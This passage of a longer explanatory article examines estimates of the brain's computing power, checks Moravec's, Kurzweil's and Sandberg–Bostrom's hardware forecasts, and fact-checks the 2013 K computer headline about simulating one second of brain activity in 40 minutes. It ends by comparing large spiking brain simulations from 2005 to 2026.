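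Using 10^16 FLOP/s as a unit does little harm if readers know that it is a choice, but it affects any result expressed in brains. Sharma calculates that the world's whole energy supply, used for computing, would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or 2 billion brains. With Carlsmith's range, the same computing power equals anything from 200 million to 2 trillion brains. Another paper that adopts 10^16 doesn't add evidence for the value, because it contains no new measurements of the brain.

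### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

A forecast based on a brain estimate can predict when machines will reach a given speed, when someone will simulate a brain, and when a machine will match human intelligence. The prediction about speed is the easiest to check. The table compares the main hardware forecasts with what machines could do.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 in a supercomputer in about 20 years | The fastest machines reached this by 1998 |
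| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030 | By 2020, a V100 had 10^14 for about $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1997 | 10^14 in a supercomputer within a decade | Roadrunner had 10^15 in 2008 |
| Moravec, 1997 | 10^14 for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Ten times too expensive in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 by 2020 | Fugaku had 4 × 10^17 in 2020, for about $1 billion |

Moravec's forecast of computing speed has been fairly accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) observed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s, and he extended the curve. Grace (2015) compared his graph with actual prices. It implied about $1 per billion FLOP/s in 2015, whereas she estimated $3. At the V100's price in 2020, a billion FLOP/s cost 10 cents. For his forecast to hold, the price must fall to 1 cent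 by the end of the decade, so that a $1,000 machine can reach 10^14 FLOP/s. Part of the fall since 2015 may reflect lower-precision arithmetic, which isn't visible when prices are compared per FLOP/s.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast is harder to judge because it depends on price. Fugaku could do 40 times the 10^16 calculations per second in his functional estimate, so Rathi counts the prediction as met, but notes that such a machine is not widely accessible. A hundred V100s would have provided the same 10^16 for about $1 million. No machine in 2020 reached Kurzweil's estimate of 10^19 for a detailed simulation.

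The predictions about intelligence depended on software as well as computer speed. Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as their developers get faster computers. His evidence came partly from robot vision, where 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex gray patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected humanlike robots to become possible before the middle of the twenty-first century, a date that has not yet arrived. Critics replied that a fast computer still needs suitable software. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this. Moravec considered computing power the factor that determined how fast AI advanced, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his book to software.

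Roadrunner's history supports the critics. In 2008 it had ten times the speed that Moravec thought sufficient, but nobody had a program that would have made it as capable as a person. However, Carlsmith lists the availability of FLOP/s as one of the main contributors to later progress in AI, which fits Moravec's view that hardware determines how fast AI advances. The programs behind that progress also needed large amounts of computing power for training, which Moravec's estimate does not include.

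Moravec also misjudged who would pay. He thought it unlikely that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person, and expected AI researchers to wait until computing became cheap. AI companies instead built some of the largest computing facilities in the world. According to Sharma, a single large training run now draws as much power as a small city for weeks.

Kurzweil expected general AI in the 2020s or 2030s and described one way to reach it by simulating the brain. Microscopic robots, which he expected by the 2020s, would scan living brains from the inside in real time, and researchers would turn the scans into models of each region. But in 2025 researchers still could not record every neuron's spikes in any animal. His date for general AI could still prove right without the scans, because most AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks trained on data rather than copied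 from a brain.

### The roadmap's dates for each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom published the most systematic forecast of when the hardware would be available. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep growing exponentially, and calculated when $1 million would buy enough for a real-time emulation at each level of detail. They did this once using the trend for supercomputers, which improved tenfold every 3.7 years, and again using the trend for commodity computers, which took 6.4 years to improve as much.

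| Level | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrical compartments | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolites | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7, proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8, protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9, location of complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10, single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

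A separate table in the roadmap gives dates for sufficient memory, most of which are earlier than the dates for processing. For level 6, the memory date is 2029, fifteen years before the processing date on the faster trend. A quoted date is therefore ambiguous without the resource (memory or processing) and the trend.

The supercomputer dates are meant for a $1 million machine but appear to be for one costing about $100 million. They start from Roadrunner, which cost about that much and had 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. Level 4 needs a thousand times as much computing power, and three tenfold improvements at 3.7 years each lead to 2019. The roadmap's formula for performance per dollar gives about 2026 for $1 million. The mistake is clearest in the advice to subtract 11.1 years for a project with $1 billion. For level 4, that would mean a machine with 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008, when the fastest in the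 world had about 10^15.

For 2020, the roadmap's formulas predict about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar on the supercomputer trend and 2.6 × 10^8 on the commodity trend. Carlsmith's figures imply 10^10 for the V100 graphics processor and 4 × 10^8 for the Fugaku supercomputer, whose price included development. The graphics processor was therefore close to the supercomputer trend, and the supercomputer was close to the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom partly foresaw this when they wrote that cheap graphics chips could improve performance per dollar by several orders of magnitude if an emulation could run on them.

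Whether the 2019 date was right depends on the same difference. At the V100's price, the chips alone for 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $100 million in 2020, so the date was nearly right for low-precision arithmetic at Roadrunner's price. It was too early for whole supercomputers, since Fugaku fell short of 10^18 in 2020 and El Capitan passed it in 2024. Sharma reports that by 2026 a single Nvidia Rubin accelerator had a peak of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so twenty would reach 10^18 at their rated peak. That rating is for 4-bit numbers, half the length that Carlsmith guesses a synaptic weight needs, and it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

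These dates mark when the computing power would be available, not when an emulation would run. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century if electrical models are detailed enough, and that emulating simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier. It is too early to check this for humans, but the early evidence for smaller brains is discouraging. In 2008 they thought computers could already handle emulations of a honeybee, with 950,000 neurons, or a sea slug, with 20,000. For a mouse at level 4, their method gives 2008 on one trend and 2023 on the other. Both dates have passed, but in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still described validated emulations of a worm and a fly as goals.

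Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the main obstacles to be computing power and funding for large scanning facilities. For small animals, the shortage of data on wiring and activity mattered more than they expected, and computing power was not the obstacle. Their dates do not cover other ways of developing AI, and they saw no clear way to measure how far those were from success.

### A probability model of brain emulation

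Hardware dates leave out scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, included both by generating 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario draws a required level of detail, centered on level 5, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then draws a growth curve for computing power, fitted to historical data, that eventually levels off. Serious work on scanning starts at a random time within 30 years and takes about a decade. The time needed to turn scans into working models varies more widely. An emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is in place:

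arrival date = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

In half of the successful scenarios, brain simulation arrives before 2064, and the middle half of the arrival dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% of the dates are before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement met in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Using a different set of data on past computers moves the median only five years, to 2059, but neuroscience becomes the most common bottleneck, at 51%, and hardware falls to 32%. The share of scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough rises from 20% to 51%. The medians count only successful scenarios, so 2059 is the midpoint for fewer than half of the scenarios in that version. With either set of data, the model gives weak support to the idea that faster computers are the main thing to wait for.

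Events since 2014 do little to test the model, because it assigns a very low probability to an emulation before 2030. Sandberg advises treating the predictions with great skepticism, since they mostly combine his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing what would follow from each guess. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, working emulations of smaller animals should give years of warning, but if neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already fast enough to run many copies.

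### Markram's claim and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram made a much bolder prediction on July 22, 2009, when he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate the human brain within ten years, and that the simulated brain would then talk to the audience as a hologram. Ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that he had not succeeded.

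By then Markram had made a similar promise for a much larger undertaking, the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in October 2013 and which built partly on the earlier Swiss project Blue Brain. Markram, its founding director, said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project's formal goal was more cautious. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the original grant proposal, which aimed to build a shared computing infrastructure and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain." The quoted passage sets no date for the emulation.

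The project ran into trouble within a year. In 2014 its three-person executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter to the European Commission, and the total later reached several hundred. A mediation committee told the project to choose concrete goals it could reach in the time available and to restore cognitive research. In February 2015 the board replaced the executive committee with a larger one.

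The Human Brain Project had expected €1 billion and received €607 million. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding, but Scientific American attributes only €406 million to the EU. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* supports Scientific American's account, because it says the €607 million includes contributions from partners.

When the project ended in September 2023, it had not simulated a whole human brain cell by cell. Its most detailed reconstructions covered small parts of the brain. A map of one area of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains about 5 million neurons, roughly 0.006% of the brain's total, and 40 billion synapses. Project researchers also built models of whole brains, but several of these represent connections between regions rather than individual cells. Doctors in a French trial with 356 patients are testing whether such models,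 fitted to each person's brain scans, can locate the source of epileptic seizures and improve surgery.

Other results had little to do with simulating a complete brain. The project produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, over 3,000 publications, and improved versions of two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Its main product was EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data, models and computing time. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the European Commission, praised these achievements and concluded that they had changed the field. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in the project, was less impressed and told *Nature* that he saw only "bits of the brain."

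Faster computers alone would not have made Markram's prediction come true. Nobody had mapped the synapses of an entire human brain, so researchers building a cell-by-cell simulation would have had to invent most of its wiring. After the project closed, the Commission continued to fund its platform, EBRAINS, with a €38 million development grant running from January 2024 until 2026.

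## Checking a headline: one second of brain activity in 40 minutes

In August 2013 news outlets around the world reported that a supercomputer had taken 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. That figure is accurate, and it measures how fast one program ran on one machine. Several outlets treated it as a measure of how far computers lagged behind the brain. Converting it into FLOP/s for a brain overstates the arithmetic in the model by a factor of about 20,000.

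### What the researchers ran

The simulation ran on the K computer in Kobe, Japan, then the fourth fastest in the world. The main figures come from *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer*, a press release published on August 2, 2013, by RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. RIKEN's partners were the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology and the German research center Forschungszentrum Jülich. The team used NEST, a free program for simulating spiking networks. A technical paper, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), describes a slightly larger network.

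| | Press release, 2013 | Technical paper, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.73 billion | 1.86 billion |
| Synapses | 10.4 trillion | 11.1 trillion |
| Processors | 82,944 | 82,944, with 8 cores each |
| Memory | about 1 petabyte | 1.07 petabytes |
| Computer time for one second | 40 minutes | 2,482 seconds, or 41 minutes |

Kunkel and colleagues cite the press release as a preliminary report of their work. They do not explain the 7% difference in size, but it is too small to affect any conclusion. They also report that the program took another 793 seconds to build the network before the simulation began.

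The simulation used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons without dendrites. Four fifths were excitatory and the rest inhibitory, but they were otherwise identical. Each received input from 6,000 others picked at random, plus random spikes from outside the network. The program updated every neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The neurons fired 4.5 times per second on average. Synapses between excitatory neurons, about 64% of the total, changed strength through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, while the rest had a fixed strength. The network did not model any brain region, layer of the cortex or sense organ.

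The researchers were testing their software and the machine, and both the press release and the paper say they were not looking for insight into the brain. Random wiring suited this test because it is the hardest case for the software, which then cannot save memory or communication by placing connected neurons on the same processor. The researchers also sized the network to fill the available memory, predicting the largest network that would fit and checking the prediction with trial runs on a single processor. Brain Blogger's *Supercomputer Simulates 1% of the Brain* (2014) says the simulated brain computed "pretty much nothing." That is fair as a description of the network's mental abilities, since the researchers gave it no task.

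### How the story changed

RIKEN wrote that the network represented only 1% of the one in the brain. Harris's (2013) *Simulating 1 second of real brain activity takes 40 minutes*, on the technology site Gigaom, included the percentage but called the run a simulation of activity "in the human brain." Four days after the announcement, De Maesschalck's (2013) *Supercomputer cluster simulates 1 second of human brain activity* summarized a story from the website ExtremeTech without giving the percentage. When the news circulated again in January 2014, UPI (2014) opened with "one second of human brain activity" and mentioned the 1% further down. ICT Career's *Single second brain model takes supercomputer 40 minutes* made the most exaggerated claim, that the researchers had modeled activity in "the entire human brain." The same article gives the number of simulated neurons as 1.73 billion, but a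 human brain has about 86 billion.

Some outlets also described the simulation as accurate, not just large. Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* calls it one of the most accurate simulations of the human brain to date. RIKEN had used "accurate" only for the mathematical description of the network, which the program achieved by giving each synapse between excitatory neurons 24 bytes of memory. The program could calculate the network's activity very precisely, but the network was random, so this precision did not make it resemble a real brain.

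CR4's *Simulating 1 Second of Real Brain Activity Takes 40 Minutes, 83K Processors* (2013), an engineering blog's reprint of a passage it credited to TG Daily, gives the memory per synapse as 24 megabytes instead of 24 bytes. The passage matches Harris's article almost word for word. According to a note on his article, the memory figure was corrected on August 3, so the reprint probably preserves the earlier version. The larger figure is wrong because 10.4 trillion synapses at 24 megabytes each would fill 250,000 petabytes, while the same sentence gives the total memory as one petabyte.

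News reports also got other numbers wrong. io9's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* gives the K computer's speed as "1016 billion operations per second," evidently a garbled version of 10^16, and TweakTown's *Supercomputer takes 40 minutes to simulate 1 second of a human brain* repeats it. That is about 10^12 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the machine's real speed. UPI reported that the simulation used 705,024 processor cores, the machine's total, but it used 663,552. Futurism's *For one second a supercomputer mimicked the human brain* describes the 40 minutes as "biological" time, but the biological time was one second.

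Writers drew opposite lessons from the result. Live Science took it as proof that one of the most powerful supercomputers could not match the brain. TOP500's *An 83,000-Processor Supercomputer Can Only Match 1% of Your Brain*, a republished Gizmodo story, suggests that the result should calm fears of a coming "Singularity." Chace, in *Startling progress in brain simulation*, used Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more transistors on each chip, to project the result forward. He also asked whether the researchers could know that they had modeled what happens inside a brain, since nobody had recorded all the activity in 1% of one.

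A brain researcher explained the run better in The Conversation's *Japanese supercomputer takes big byte out of the brain*. He compared the simulation to a vast motorway network with simulated cars, built before anyone had studied how it copes with holiday traffic. He also noted that the brain's wiring is highly organized and that changing a simulation's parameters can greatly change its results. But he equated the network with about 1% of the brain's "raw processing power," which does not follow from the network's neuron or synapse count.

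### One percent of what?

RIKEN did not explain how it arrived at 1%. The figure fits the network's share of the brain's synapses if the brain has 10^15 of them, as the University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* assumes. In its own account, OIST, the Okinawa institute, assumed hundreds of billions of neurons with about 10,000 synapses each. That makes at least 2 × 10^15 synapses, so the network's share would be about 0.5% or less.

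Dividing by other totals gives much larger shares. In a paper on IBM's cortical simulations, Ananthanarayanan (2009) used totals of 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses for the cortex alone. The table shows the press release's counts as shares of several published totals.

| What is counted | Total | Source of the total | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 200 billion | TOP500 | 0.9% |
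| Neurons in the brain | 86 billion | Usual estimate | 2% |
| Neurons in the cortex | 20 billion | Ananthanarayanan | 9% |
| Synapses in the brain | 10^15 | University of Manchester | 1% |
| Synapses in the cortex | 2 × 10^14 | Ananthanarayanan | 5% |
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | Futurism | 10% |

The record run also simulated more neurons than it could have with a natural number of synapses per neuron. Kunkel and colleagues put that number at about 10,000, and their other test network had 11,250, but the record run used 6,000. Every synapse has to be stored, which limits how many neurons fit on each core.

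In 2018, members of the same team described the networks that supercomputers could then handle as up to 10% of the human cortex (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*). The 2013 network was already about that size, since its 1.73 billion neurons are 11% of the 16 billion in a human cortex. "1% of the brain" and "10% of the cortex" can therefore describe networks of about the same size.

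### The tempting calculation

The headline seems to contain everything needed to calculate the brain's computing power. The K computer had a rating of about 10.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. To run in real time, the simulation would have to go 2,400 times faster, and to cover a whole brain it would have to be 100 times larger:

10.5 × 10^15 × 2,400 × 100 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That is 25,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. It is also close to the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s that he derived from an artificial network imitating the dendrites of a pyramidal cell. The match is a coincidence and supports neither figure, because the neurons simulated on the K computer had no dendrites.

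Several people made part of this calculation in 2013. Harris estimated that the K computer would need nearly two and a half days to simulate one second of a whole brain if computing time grew in proportion to the network, which he called "a big if." Multiplying 40 minutes by 100 gives 2.8 days. A reader of CR4 converted the same second into about 6,300 years of work for a single processor, which is ten times too many. Running 82,944 processors for 40 minutes equals 6.3 years of work for one processor, and 100 times that is 630 years.

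The main flaw is that the calculation uses the machine's rating as if the program had kept every arithmetic unit busy for 40 minutes. If NEST had been badly written and run at half the speed, the slowdown would have been 4,800, and the estimate of the brain's computing power would have doubled. Better software lowers the estimate. *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* reports that by 2022, simulations at the scale of the brain were only about ten times slower than real time.

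The factor of 100 is also uncertain. It comes from the 1% share, and a 10% share would make it only 10. A network 100 times larger also might not take 100 times as much computing.

In the press release, Markus Diesmann, who led the project, made a more modest extrapolation. He reasoned that if petascale computers could represent 1% of the brain's network, exascale computers could simulate all of it. An exascale machine is about 100 times as fast as the K computer. If it also had 100 times the memory, it could hold a network 100 times larger, but each part of the machine would have as much work as before, so simulating one second would still take 40 minutes at best. Diesmann was predicting the size of the network, not real-time speed. io9 called his prediction grandiose because of the 40 minutes, and UPI wrote that an exascale computer would match the brain's processing speed.

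### The arithmetic the model needed

A better estimate counts the operations in the model, using the earlier formula for synapses and neurons. Kunkel and colleagues report that updating a neuron takes on the order of 10 FLOP per time step. They give no figure for a spike arriving at a synapse, so the table uses an assumed 10 FLOP, the middle value in the earlier worked estimate. For plasticity, the table includes two updates of 10 FLOP each per spike, as before.

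| Part of the model | Calculation for one simulated second | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron updates | 1.86 × 10^9 neurons × 10,000 steps × 10 | 1.9 × 10^14 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 1.11 × 10^13 synapses × 4.5 spikes × 10 | 5.0 × 10^14 |
| Plasticity | 7.1 × 10^12 synapses × 4.5 spikes × 20 | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Total | | 1.3 × 10^15 |

The table leaves out the random spikes from outside the network. If the program draws one random number per neuron at each step, generating these spikes probably adds about as much arithmetic as updating the neurons.

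In the same 2,482 seconds, the processors could have done far more. The rating of 10.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s is for the whole machine, and the run used 94% of its processors, which could together do about 9.9 × 10^15:

9.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2,482 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The model's arithmetic took about 1/19,000 of the operations the machine could have performed in 40 minutes. If the machine had spent time only on that arithmetic, it would have finished in 0.13 seconds, more than seven times faster than real time. The assumed 10 FLOP per event may be too low, but 100 FLOP would raise the total only to 1.2 × 10^16, about 1/2,000 of what was available.

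Multiplying the count by 100, which treats the network as 1% of a brain, gives about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a real-time model of a whole brain, slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range. If the network amounted to 10% of a brain, the result would be 1.3 × 10^16. The network's firing rate of 4.5 spikes per second is also higher than the 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith uses, and at one spike per second the 1.3 × 10^17 figure falls to about 4 × 10^16. All of these figures estimate the compute needed to simulate a very simple model.

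### Where the 40 minutes went

Most of the time went into finding and moving data. Kunkel and colleagues write that most operations in such a simulation come from random memory access during spike delivery. Each core held about 2,800 neurons and 17 million synapses. At 16 to 24 bytes each, the synapses took up about 350 megabytes, far too much for the cache, the small, fast memory next to the core. An arriving spike could affect a synapse stored anywhere in that space, so the core usually had to wait for the synapse's data to arrive from the slower main memory.

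A comparison of two versions of NEST supports this explanation. Kunkel and colleagues simulated the same networks with the old and the new version, so the model's arithmetic did not change. The new version stored each synapse more compactly and typically ran faster, especially on large parts of the machine. The researchers therefore concluded that memory access accounted for an important part of the computing time.

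The way NEST communicated spikes added a great deal of work. Whenever a neuron fired, the program reported the spike to every processor, and each of the 663,552 cores checked a table to see whether it held any of the neuron's targets. A neuron with about 6,000 targets can have them on at most 6,000 cores, so more than 99% of the checks found nothing. The network produced about 8.4 billion spikes in the simulated second, which comes to

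8.4 × 10^9 spikes × 663,552 cores ≈ 5.6 × 10^15 checks

This is about four times the number of arithmetic operations in the table above. Spread over 2,482 seconds, it gives each core about 300 nanoseconds per spike. A fetch from main memory commonly takes around 100 nanoseconds, so a few fetches per spike could account for the entire 40 minutes. Kunkel and colleagues do not break down the time this way, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

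Sending the spikes between processors probably took much less time than sorting through them. The program exchanged spikes every 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time, or 667 times in all, and each interval took about 3.7 seconds to compute. In the largest exchange that Kunkel and colleagues measured, a processor received roughly 190 megabytes, which a network link carrying 5 gigabytes per second can deliver in 0.04 seconds. Coordinating more than 80,000 processors takes longer, and a processor that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next interval.

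The tables also used much of the memory. The machine's 1.07 petabytes work out to 96 bytes per synapse, about four times the 24 bytes that the press reported. By the paper's figures, the synapses took up about 0.23 petabytes and the lists that held them another 0.27. The tables needed about 0.4 petabytes, more than the synapses, because every core kept an entry for every neuron in the network.

This is another reason not to multiply by 100. Adding neurons makes the table on every core longer, and adding cores creates more tables. According to R&D World, a network the size of the human brain would have required 100 times as much memory per processor as supercomputers had. Researchers later removed this limit with a new way of building the network, so that the memory each processor needs no longer grows with the network's total size.

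### Questions to ask about a similar report

- Which neuron model did the researchers use, and did the wiring come from measurements of a brain or from a random number generator?
- If the report gives a percentage, does it refer to neurons or synapses, in the cortex or the whole brain, and what total does it assume?
- How often did the neurons fire, and how long was the time step?
- How much computer time did one simulated second take, and does that include building the network?
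- Does a figure in FLOP/s describe what the machine could do or what the program did?
- Did memory, communication or arithmetic limit the simulation's size and speed?
- Did the model perform any task, or was the run a test of the software?
- Do the numbers agree when multiplied together, for example bytes per synapse times synapses and total memory?

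## Comparing brain simulations from 2005 to 2026

The network simulated on the K computer in 2013 had about a tenth as many synapses as the lowest common estimate for the human brain. By 2026, researchers had simulated a network that reached that estimate. The simulations in between differ so much in wiring, level of detail and speed that a single figure isn't enough to rank them.

Two of the main runs used K again. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki simulated a flat piece of cortex (*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, 2019). Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki simulated the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contains 80% of the brain's neurons (*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, 2020). Two other networks have as many neurons as a whole human brain. Lu, Zeng and colleagues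 ran one on a Chinese cluster of graphics processors (*Digital Twin Brain*, 2023), and Feng, Lyu and colleagues ran the other on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine (*CerebroSim*, 2026). Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues tested software intended for JUPITER, a new supercomputer at Jülich in Germany (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). In the table, a node is one of the many separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

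| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown | Evidence from real brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | about 100 billion | almost 10^15 | spiking | — | — | — |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | spiking | 147,456 processors | 643 for each spike per second | Wiring based on cat anatomy |
| IBM, Compass, 2012 | 65 billion (530 billion in another run) | 16 trillion in the 65-billion run | neurons of the TrueNorth chip | Blue Gene/Q | 388 in the 65-billion run | Wiring based on the macaque brain |
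| Cortex on K, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 63,504 nodes | 322 to 350 | Mouse anatomy; average firing rate |
| Cerebellum on K, 2020 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 82,944 nodes | 578 | Firing rates and an eye movement compared with animals |
| Digital Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 | Wiring from human brain scans; activity compared with scans |
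| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | biophysical | 145,728 nodes | — | — |
| Jülich's software test, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | single-point | 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo | — | None; random wiring |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | unknown | Wiring from human brain scans |

Some of these figures are second-hand. Yamaura and colleagues mention Izhikevich's run but note that its details were never described. The mouse cortex figures come from Feng and colleagues, and those for IBM's runs of 1.6 and 65 billion neurons come from Lu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues give the 2009 network 0.887 trillion synapses in their text and 8.87 trillion in a table. The larger number is more plausible because it gives about 5,500 synapses per neuron, and IBM's earlier models had 6,300 to 8,000. The same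 table lists 416 seconds for the cerebellum instead of 578, a figure that comes from a smaller test on 1,024 nodes.

### What a neuron count leaves out

The cerebellum simulation had eleven times as many neurons as the 2019 cortex simulation but less than a quarter as many synapses. About 99% of its neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have few connections, so it averages only 79 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,100 in the cortex model. Yamaura and colleagues suggest that simulating the cerebellum accomplishes 80% of a whole-brain simulation, but measured by synapses, which take up most of the memory, the figure is at most about 5%.

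The two networks with 86 billion neurons are also thinly connected. CerebroSim has about 1,200 synapses per neuron and the Digital Brain about 560, compared with the usual estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 for the human brain. Lu and colleagues gave each cortical neuron 1,000 inputs and note that users can adjust this number to suit their computing resources. Their graphics processors had a total of 224 terabytes of memory, less than 5 bytes per synapse, which left little room for more synapses.

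Using more detailed neurons does far more to reduce the size of the network a computer can simulate. The Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex used biophysical neurons, which represent a cell's electrical properties in much more detail than integrate-and-fire neurons do. It had about 62 neurons on each node, whereas CerebroSim had 4.7 million. LineShine's nodes are more powerful than Fugaku's, but most of the difference comes from the neuron models. The mouse cortex simulation would rank last by number of neurons, though its neurons are the most realistic.

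### The same machine, 17 times faster per synapse

The runs on K show how much a slowdown depends on software and wiring. Igarashi and colleagues give the slowdown of their cortex model as about 350, and Yamaura and colleagues, the same three researchers, later gave 322 seconds for one second of activity. Dividing the time by the number of synapses allows a comparison with 2013:

2013: 2,482 seconds ÷ 11.1 trillion synapses ≈ 224 seconds per trillion

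2019: 322 seconds ÷ 24.5 trillion synapses ≈ 13 seconds per trillion

The later run took one-seventeenth as much time per synapse, or one-sixteenth if the slowdown was 350, and used 23% fewer nodes.

Both networks consisted of integrate-and-fire neurons that fired about four times per second on average, and both programs advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The most important difference was the wiring. In 2013 a neuron's inputs could come from anywhere in the network, whereas in 2019 the probability of a connection fell with distance and no connection reached further than 1.3 millimeters. This let the researchers cut the cortex into square tiles 1.3 millimeters wide and give each node one tile. About 47% of the connections stayed within a node, and the rest led only to the eight neighboring tiles. Each node exchanged about 85 megabytes per simulated second, less than half of what a processor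 in the 2013 simulation could receive in just one of its 667 exchanges.

The synapses in the 2019 model also had fixed strengths, while most of those in the 2013 network could change strength. Each synapse in the 2019 model took up 14 bytes instead of 16 to 24, and each neuron had about a third fewer synapses. Both networks were easier to simulate than a real cortex in some respects. The 2019 model had no long fibers joining distant regions, and its method works well only if there are few such fibers.

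Yamaura and colleagues report that a later run on K with NEST, the program used in 2013, took about 800 seconds for a random network with 16.8 trillion synapses, or 48 seconds per trillion. This result helps separate the effect of software from that of wiring. If the two random networks were otherwise alike, better software made the simulation almost five times faster. Local wiring and the other differences would account for the remaining factor of 3.6.

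The German supercomputer JUQUEEN allows a cleaner comparison because the old and new versions of the NEST simulation code ran on the same machine. TOP500's *Software breakthrough paves the way for full brain simulations on exascale supercomputers* reports that simulating one second of activity in a network of 520 million neurons and 5.8 trillion synapses took 28.5 minutes with the old code and 5.2 minutes with the new. The simulation went from 1,710 times slower than real time to 312 times slower.

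Slowdown also depends on how active the network is. IBM's 2009 figure of 643 is the slowdown for each spike per second of average firing rate. At the 19.1 spikes per second that Lu and colleagues list for that run, the total slowdown is about 12,300. The Digital Brain was less sensitive to activity. It took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired 7 times per second, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. A straight line fitted to these results suggests that it would still take about 46 seconds if no neurons fired.

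At the lowest of these rates, the Digital Brain took about a tenth as much time per synapse as the 2019 run on K. But its machine had about 15 times the peak performance of the part of K used in 2019, and the program used time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1. The improvement may therefore be due entirely to the faster machine and longer time steps, not to better software.

Slowdown limits which questions researchers can study. With a slowdown of 578, one minute of cerebellar activity takes almost ten hours to simulate. Learning a movement takes hours or days, and simulating a single hour would occupy all of K for 24 days. Smaller models can run faster, and the same group had already simulated a cerebellum with a billion neurons, about the size of a cat's, in real time on another Japanese supercomputer.

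### What Jülich has shown for JUPITER

Golosio and colleagues estimate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, but they did not simulate a whole cortex on it. Their largest run had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and used Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose rules prevented a larger run. The JUPITER estimate is for 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses as that run.

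The estimate relies on an unusual feature of their software, which is that each copy of the program, called a process, sets up its share of the network without exchanging data with the others. Four processes on one node can therefore build their parts as if thousands of others existed, and researchers can measure the memory and time this takes. But no spikes travel through the network in such a test, so researchers cannot use it to measure how fast a cortex-sized simulation would run.

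With the setting that uses the least memory, the memory estimates agreed with real runs on up to 1,024 graphics processors. The memory needed per processor stopped growing at very large sizes because each neuron has a fixed number of inputs, which limits how many neurons elsewhere a process must track. With the two fastest settings, real runs needed more memory than estimated.

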